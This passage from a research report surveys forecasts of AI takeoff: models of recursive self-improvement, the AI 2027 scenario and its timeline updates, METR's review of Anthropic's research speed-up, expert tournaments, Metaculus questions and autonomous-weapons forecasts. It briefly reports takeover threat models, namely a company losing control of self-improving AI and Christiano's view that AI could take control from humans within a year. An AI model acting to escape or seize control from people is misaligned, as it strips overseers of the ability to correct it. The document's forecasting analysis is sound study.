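| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | 98 months |

Progress therefore speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better, and a modest difference in *r* determines whether that takes two years or eight. If *r* stayed at 1.25 forever, quality would become infinite after 31 months. That can't happen, so *r* must eventually fall, but the formula doesn't show when.

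Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues showed in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) how to estimate *r* from past data. If growth has been steady, *r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The estimates of algorithmic progress they collected range from 1.5-fold a year for the initial training of small models to tenfold for the whole process. The stock of chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year and total staff at the leading companies two- to threefold, though the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate. If research effort as a whole grew threefold a year, *r* is about 0.4 at the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress and 2.1 at the highest. Past data therefore leave open whether progress would accelerate.

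### Fixed compute and slow experiments

AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments, which need chips. The simple case leaves this out by assuming that software twice as good makes research twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other work that never went directly into a product. A cleverer system can choose better experiments, but it can't make a given experiment run on fewer chips unless it also finds a more efficient method.

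If doubling software quality multiplies the pace of research by only 2^*q*, the time for each doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/*r* − *q*). With *r* at 1.25 and *q* at 0.5, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, so progress slows down instead of speeding up as it did in the table. Progress accelerates only if *r* × *q* is above 1, so a severe enough shortage of chips can prevent acceleration even when the return to research is high.

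The severity of the shortage would depend on whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out by studying how AI companies divided their spending between researchers and compute as prices changed. One version of their model implied that researchers and compute are good substitutes, but another, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on leading models, implied that they are not.

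Acceleration can also stop because little is left to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs on chips. If it uses 50% of what the hardware can do, better code can at most double the speed. AI is likely to help most with problems like this, where a test can immediately confirm an improvement, and less with designing new kinds of network. Growth would then speed up only until the remaining problems were ones AI can't help with. They also separate the "narrow" skills needed for AI research from the "broad" ones needed in the rest of the economy, because AI could improve rapidly at the first without doing so at the second. This distinction matters a great deal for forecasts of superhuman machine intelligence, because such intelligence would have to cover all domains.

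The researchers then roughly estimated whether the loop is now strong enough for AI to keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in staff or compute. They found that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Productivity gains reported by engineers imply that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents came into use. At 14 index points a year, a 9% gain per point makes research about 3.3 times as productive each year, compared with seven times at 15%.

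By this estimate, AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself. But the 9% is an average that has lately been rising, and it depends on engineers' guesses about their own productivity. In a July 2026 note published by METR, two of the economists called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### AI 2027 and the forecasts that followed

The best-known takeoff forecast is a story. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described month by month how an American company might automate its own research and lose control of the result, with a second ending in which it slows down in time. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, another of the writers, is a forecaster with a strong record. They date the takeoff by a series of milestones, whose names and definitions have changed slightly since:

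- **Automated coder:** a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- **Superintelligence:** AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In the story, the company has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the year. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that these dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028, but they kept 2027 because he still thought it the single most likely year, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time. Other members of the team had later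 medians. When a spread of dates has a long late tail, the most likely year comes before the median, so a reader who took the title as the forecast got a date that was too early.

Their medians first moved later and then much earlier.

| Date of forecast | Whose | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
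| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the update | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |

In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had, largely because the team now expected less help from AI before that point. Press reports, such as Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, gave the forecast dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. Three months after the new model, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder more than a year earlier.

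In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reduced their reliance on METR's time horizon in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had never known what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to measure how many times as fast the companies' engineers work with AI, subtract 1 to get the gain, and assume the gain keeps doubling at the same rate. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast and the gain doubles every six months, they will work twice as fast after six months and three times as fast after a year. Their forecast dates moved only slightly.

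The team also compared the story with events and found that the quantities it measured had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that the speed-up AI gave to research, on which the story depends, was only 17% of what the writers had predicted. Company revenue was at 80% and has since overtaken the prediction, according to a reply from the team. At 65% of the pace, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would stretch to about 51 and end in mid-2029. But that calculation is useful only if the quantities that lag least are the ones that matter, which Second Thoughts had good reason to doubt.

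### The November update

The latest change came after METR reported on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months before, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

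They tried several ways of using the report to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing which experiments to run.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much faster they work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
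| Extend the rising research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but their agreement adds little evidence because most of the methods use the same few months of data from one company. The team also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would exist before 2028.

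METR's uncertainty matters more than the choice of method. It would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 for the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 for the top. A factor of 1.2 would give forecasters little reason to change their forecast dates, since Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had already expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports Greenblatt's estimate.

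These forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows down. That assumption became open to question in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance to a superhuman researcher in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 25% chance to a slowdown that would delay it past 2027, her overall probability is 0.75 × 0.6, or 45%.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. According to the same article, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano went further than the team and thought that AI could take control from humans within 6 to 12 months.

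### Measurements from inside the companies

Until METR's investigation, nearly all the evidence about automated AI research came from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, but acknowledged that AI could not yet develop its own successor. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, as rated by Anthropic's own models. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which handles well-defined tasks of a few days while people choose the research priorities.

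These figures measure AI's share of the work, but forecasters need to know how much AI speeds up research. AI could write all the code without speeding up research much if people still spent most of their time deciding what to test and waiting for results.

Anthropic set a threshold based directly on the pace of progress, which is reached when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years' progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said its models had not reached this threshold. That judgement should be treated with caution, because METR (2026) had found in May that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The staff survey behind that earlier report had a small sample and coarse questions, and the argument did not account for the chance of a large acceleration before full automation.

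METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that the company's test scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained that this figure, based partly on three unreleased models, was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez wrote in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a single discovery might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

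Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold depends on whether the threshold counts all progress or only the part due to AI. Total progress had roughly doubled, and Cotra concluded from this that the company had crossed the threshold. On the narrower reading, the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures falls short. The benchmarks also cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

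Doubled progress does not prove that there is a self-sustaining loop either. Cunningham and colleagues' test for one is whether progress would accelerate if compute stopped growing, and Anthropic's compute was still growing, though no faster than before.

Staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, but they illustrate how bottlenecks work. If the 12-fold figure were right and AI made overall progress only 1.7 times as fast, about 55% of the original research time must go to work that AI doesn't speed up. Even if AI did everything else instantly, progress would be only 1.8 times as fast. To do much more, AI would have to take over the slow part, for example by choosing experiments well enough that fewer are needed.

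METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions, saying that publishing the evidence could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR's estimate is the best available, but it applies to one company over one year.

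### Dates from the people building the systems

By April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years. Anthropic was the most specific, expecting "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described this as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for naming a date, tries to define "powerful AI" precisely enough to score the prediction, and calls its arrival on time unlikely.

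OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a target. By its own assessment, the company met its intern goal on schedule, which is mild evidence that it will meet this one too. The leaders of these companies know more than outsiders about unreleased systems, but they also benefit when investors expect those systems to be powerful.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) brought together company insiders and academics in September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Davidson. The paper notes that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating research projects of several months by mid-2028. The author list shows that concern about a fast takeoff has spread beyond a small circle of forecasters,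 but the paper adds little evidence about the date because it relies on the same disputed trends and parameters as other forecasts.

### The case against a fast takeoff

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, rejects the premise of these forecasts. He argues that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text and lack the working model of the physical world that people and animals use to plan. If he is right, even making language models a thousand times more efficient would not bring them to that level.

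But the loop can work even if the models aren't the final design, as long as they are good enough at AI research to find a better one. LeCun's objection therefore counts against a fast takeoff if finding a better design takes the abilities he thinks language models lack. There is some evidence that it might, since models that wrote excellent code produced nothing METR's researchers could use when asked to design new evaluations.

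Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI critic, dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction. He has long argued that neural networks are unreliable in situations unlike their training data, and AI research is supposed to produce such situations. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, thinks that real-world inertia will slow any transformation of society. His argument is strong for armies and economies but weaker for an AI company, which can adopt its own new model the same day.

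Ramez Naam's finding that AI is far less reliable on real research tasks than on benchmarks also counts against a fast takeoff, but less so for work that can be tested quickly. Unreliable AI can still speed up an optimisation, because a researcher can run ten attempts and keep the one that passes the test, although this doesn't work for a judgement that takes months to prove wrong.

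## Tournaments and standing expert panels, 2022 to 2026

Most takeoff forecasts come from people who have followed AI for years and know one another's arguments. Forecasting tournaments bring in outsiders with a record of accuracy on other subjects. The organisers choose the participants, ask for written reasons as well as numbers, let participants revise their answers, and later score those answers. A standing panel answers questions repeatedly, so readers can also see who has changed their mind. One-off surveys such as those by AI Impacts have much larger samples but lack most of these checks.

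The outsiders are usually "superforecasters". Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament on world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and each year moved the most accurate 2%, the superforecasters, into teams of their own, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. They stayed unusually accurate in later years, but their record mostly covers geopolitical questions that could be settled within a year or two.

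### The persuasion tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American nonprofit, held a tournament on threats to humanity with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Participants first answered alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed groups. They typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

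FRI could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts for that year, so it paid participants for accuracy on nearer-term questions, for arguments that persuaded others, and for correctly predicting other participants' answers, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) supports the last of these methods, called reciprocal scoring. It relies on the idea that the best way to predict a well-informed group's answer is to work out the right one. If the whole group shares a mistake, though, reciprocal scoring rewards participants for predicting that mistake.

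Two questions were about human-level AI. One was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by a given year that AGI existed. The other was when a single "advanced AI" system would pass a two-hour Turing test against a judge trying to expose it, answer questions well in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The median answers come from a summary by Rose Hadshar and FRI.

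| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| By 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| By 2100 | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Median date for "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Number of people answering | 27–34 | 12–24 | 5–9 |

Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, so replacing one or two of them could have changed their median considerably. The definition also affected the forecasts. In a questionnaire after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median chance of 13% that by 2070 AI would be a cheap and complete substitute for human labour or have an equally profound effect. Superforecasters had given a higher chance that Bostrom's verdict would come by 2050. FRI did not ask when superhuman machine intelligence would arrive.

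### Why so few people changed their minds

Experts and superforecasters disagreed about as much at the end of the tournament as they had at the start. The median expert estimated a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%, and AI was the threat they disagreed about most, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

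Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, point out that how little the participants' forecasts converged would be puzzling if they had weighed the evidence methodically, since people who share evidence should move closer together. They think participants looked for confirmation of what they already believed, and did so more freely about distant dates because they would not soon be proved wrong. Those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were.

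Participants had more mundane explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought that 59 questions left too little time for the few that mattered, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman level. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, and many of his fellow superforecasters thought recent progress was hype. Others commenting on FRI's announcement complained about slow written exchanges with teammates they knew only by username. One commenter said that 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters had dropped out.

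About 42% of the experts who took part had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which is much concerned with AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may therefore come from their different social circles.

Differing views on when AGI will arrive explain little of the disagreement about AI risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) told superforecasters to assume AGI by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction through AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later, longer debate that FRI organised between sceptics and worried forecasters. The two groups did not seem to disagree strongly about progress in many near-term AI capabilities, so new benchmark results may resolve less of the disagreement about risk than critics of either side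 hope.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By the second half of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasting items. Four of the 38 were AI test results. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to each of those four outcomes.

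| Test | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each result is treated as a yes-or-no event, the average Brier score is 0.58 for the AI experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters, both much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. But all four results depended on how fast AI, especially language models, improved, so the misses are closer to one large error than to four independent ones. Superforecasters also underestimated training costs. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but according to a 2023 leak, GPT-4's cost $63 million.

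Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was (the superforecasters predicted $4.50 a kilogram and the experts $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50), and they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both technologies, so they were less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

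Individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of many people's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but even the medians showed no sign of beating the extended trend. A planner who can measure a trend should therefore want a good reason before paying for a panel's forecast to use instead.

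### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with new questions roughly every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its 339 experts as the sort of people governments would consult: highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

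In LEAP's second wave, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public replied, according to *Wave 2* (2025) from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). The response rate was 82% for the expert panel, compared with 15% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The two rates are not equivalent because FRI chose whom to invite and LEAP's experts had already agreed to join. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and had to explain their answers.

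The experts disagree widely. A quarter of them expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, differences between experts account for 51% of the variation, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other 49%. Profession explains little of the disagreement, because economists, computer scientists, policy researchers and people in the industry gave broadly similar forecasts.

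Surveying the same people repeatedly lets FRI separate changes of opinion from changes in who replied. In the summer of 2025 and again the following spring, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small for nine months of rapid progress, and about three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

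### The disputed 23%

In LEAP's first wave, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid version, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. FRI then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. In November 2025, FRI published this predicted share of panellists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

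An expert's probability of rapid progress can differ widely from the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid". Suppose she gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. She should then expect a share of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 22.5%. A second expert gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and nobody to choose it if it doesn't. His answer is 0.25 × 0.9, also 22.5%, although he thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely as she does.

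Within days of publication, Bouchard (2025) raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, analyzed it in detail. By early December FRI had corrected its wording, which now states that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that progress was rapid.

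FRI defended the question itself. It argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count how the panel votes, so FRI can score the forecasts and reward accuracy. It also denied that the mistake affected the report's main findings. titotal found both points reasonable but wanted FRI to ask for each expert's own probability as well. The correction also leaves unclear which question people thought they were answering. The descriptions ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The 23% is therefore weak evidence about what experts believe, even when worded correctly.

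Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario already assumed a lot, including household robots that load dishwashers and AI able to do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Someone who expected less progress had no better option to choose. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covers slower outcomes too, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. That is a fair answer about the logic, but starting the list so high may still have raised people's expectations.

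### Why "AGI in 2050" misstates the result

The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, included a question about AGI. FRI's definition required a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in a single occupation would be enough to delay AGI. The system also had to be on sale, which excluded any that a company kept for its own use, and to cost at most five times as much as the human labour.

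FRI asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and for the year in which they would agree if they did. It did not ask directly when the system would exist. The median expert gave an 80% probability and, if that happened, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median probability was also 80%, and their median year was 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

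The experts' median of 2050 is for the date a panel votes that AGI exists, assuming such a vote happens before 2100. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the overall probabilities are roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with a median of about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers. The panel might also recognise AGI late or declare it too early, so the date of the vote could differ from the date AGI arrives.

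The form of the question was better than in 2025, because FRI asked for the probability of a definite event, a majority vote, instead of the expected size of the vote. But a footnote to its article describes AGI as AI that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a different standard from the one in the text.

The experts' nearer-term forecasts in the same wave are hard to reconcile. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tests was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which is 1.2 doublings in about eight months. Reaching eight hours would take another 1.2 doublings, yet the median expert gave only even odds of reaching it by about 2030. The corresponding date for superforecasters was 2028. The medians need not come from the same people, and some panellists may have expected the trend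 to slow. But on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, already close to the experts' forecast for the end of the year.

The gap between experts and superforecasters was much narrower than in 2022, when superforecasters' date for "advanced AI" was 14 years later than experts'. The definitions and most of the people are different, so this doesn't prove that superforecasters moved towards the experts' view. It does make it harder to say in 2026 that superforecasters are more sceptical than experts.

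### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts, including on autonomous weapons. Each of its two best-known AI questions sets precise conditions, all of which a single system must meet.

| "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it |
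| Score at least 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to | Average at least 90% on exam questions in many subjects, with no subject below 75% |
| Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with little exposure to past papers | Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from its instructions |

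On 31 October 2022, the median Metaculus forecasts were 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for general AI. That day, the superforecasters in FRI's tournament forecast 2060 for a test much like the one for general AI, but with the Atari game in place of the model car. By 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed medians of August 2028 for weakly general AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for general AI, from about 1,900. The median for weakly general AI was in the same year as before ChatGPT's release, and the median for general AI was about eight years earlier.

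*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, put the Metaculus forecasts for general AI at about five years from 2025, or roughly 2030, even with the robotics condition. The July median was about two years later, although benchmark scores had kept rising. In 2026, by contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts to earlier dates.

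Metaculus doesn't record why its median moves, but the passage of time can explain part of the shift, even without bad news about AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks the event is equally likely in each year that remains, with a median wait of five years. In January 2025, her median date is January 2030. If the event hasn't happened by July 2026, her median wait is still five years, so her median date moves to July 2031. The date will keep moving later unless she sees strong evidence that the event is getting closer.

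Higher benchmark scores may not bring a Metaculus question closer to resolving, because language models did well on the exam and programming conditions long ago. The remaining conditions require a robot to build a model car, or one system to learn an old video game, and somebody has to run the test and publish the result. AI companies have little commercial reason to do so. A Metaculus date can therefore stay the same, or move later, while AI becomes much more capable at paid work.

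### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, found little work on the accuracy of long-range forecasts and proposed testing whether people who forecast well at short range also do so at long range. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) designed its 2022 tournament partly to test this, with questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050.

Comparisons so far between people's short-range accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks have found correlations close to zero, with the most accurate forecasters neither more nor less worried than the rest. These results rule out the argument that good forecasters have shown AI risk to be small, and also the argument that they have shown it to be large. They don't show that short-range skill is useless at long range, because nobody yet knows whose long-range forecasts are right. The measure of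 skill was also noisy, since it used only 38 resolved questions and participants differed little in accuracy, and noise tends to hide a real correlation.

Studies of older predictions show that accuracy falls as the forecast period gets longer. Kott and Perconti cite a study by Fye and colleagues in which 38 to 39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead were successful, compared with 14% of longer ones. These figures don't track individual forecasters, so the best at short range could still be the best at long range, even if they are right much less often.

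The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. Their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081 if he hasn't, a difference too small to matter, and 0.98 and 0.83 if he has, in which case both groups will have been badly wrong.

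## Forecasts and targets for autonomous weapons since the invasion of Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Forecasters have studied autonomous weapons much less than AGI, and the few estimates they have published on these weapons come from small groups. Governments have set many targets for buying drones since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and several of the deadlines have passed.

### What thirty experts expected in 2021

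*Negative Multiplicity* (Favaro, Renic and Kühn 2022), a report from Hamburg's institute for peace research, contains 30 experts' estimates for twelve emerging military technologies in the United States, Russia and China. The experts gave their estimates in the autumn of 2021, a few months before the invasion.

The researchers used a nine-point scale of technology readiness. Levels 1 to 3 cover research, 4 to 6 development and 7 to 9 deployment. A technology reaches level 7 when somebody demonstrates a prototype under operational conditions, and level 9 when a finished system has been proven under the same conditions. The experts scored the technologies they felt able to judge, in each country, for 2021, 2030 and 2040. They also explained what was driving or delaying each one and estimated its effect on nuclear stability and on the protection of civilians.

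Four of the twelve technologies were uses of AI: in command and intelligence, weapons, cyber operations, and information warfare. Autonomous vehicles had no category of their own. "AI for weapons" included both machines that strike by themselves and software that helps people choose targets, so its scores don't give a date for autonomous weapons alone.

On average, the experts placed all twelve technologies in the deployment band by 2040 in all three countries, but only half of them by 2030. They considered AI for cyber operations and information warfare already highly deployable in 2021.

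For almost every technology, the experts disagreed more about 2021 than about the later years. They gave AI for cyber operations identical scores for 2030 and 2040. Disagreement usually grows with the length of the forecast, as it did on RAND's panels in 1964, but the scale probably hides that growth here, because someone who expects a technology to mature in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2039 can both give it a 9 for 2040. Favaro and colleagues also suspected that choosing 2040 as the last year had encouraged experts to treat it as the finishing date.

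Level 7 is also a low threshold for force planners. The X-47B, the Navy drone that landed itself on a carrier in 2013, would have reached it, but the Navy never bought an operational version.

The experts' written comments are more useful than their dates. They listed poor data, unreliable algorithms, complicated battlefields and enemy countermeasures as obstacles to AI in weapons, and several doubted that such weapons would perform as well as advocates expected. For AI in command and intelligence, they thought the United States had enough money but bought slowly, lacked doctrine and would struggle to connect new software to old systems. All 30 experts worked in Western Europe or North America, so the scores for Russia and China came only from people working outside those countries.

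Favaro and colleagues cited Kott and Perconti's check of old forecasts in support of their method. They wrote that forecasts about physical technologies had been more accurate than those about information technologies, but Kott and Perconti had found the opposite, which is slightly more encouraging for a study of AI.

By 2026 AI for weapons had arguably reached level 9 in one narrow function, following a target through the last few hundred metres after a pilot has selected it. Both armies in Ukraine use some drones that do this. Choosing the target without a pilot is much harder, and a single score for "AI for weapons" can't distinguish between these tasks.

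### The G20 weapons question

In 2025 Metaculus asked forecasters when a G20 member would first field lethal AI weapons that operate without a human in the loop. In August 2025 their median was May 2031, with a 25% chance by April 2029, a 75% chance by July 2037, and a 7.4% chance of it happening after January 2050. By October the median was April 2031 and the 75% date was June 2036, according to the page for a related question, Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021). There were 17 forecasters in both months, so one person changing their forecast could explain the difference.

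Under a literal reading, the event may already have happened. Years ago, China and India, both G20 members, bought the Israeli Harpy, a drone that homes in on radio signals. The Harpy fits the common definition of an autonomous weapon, as stated by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, but the forecasters evidently had something more sophisticated in mind. Russia's V2U would be a better candidate, though the evidence for its autonomy comes largely from Ukraine, Russia's opponent in the war.

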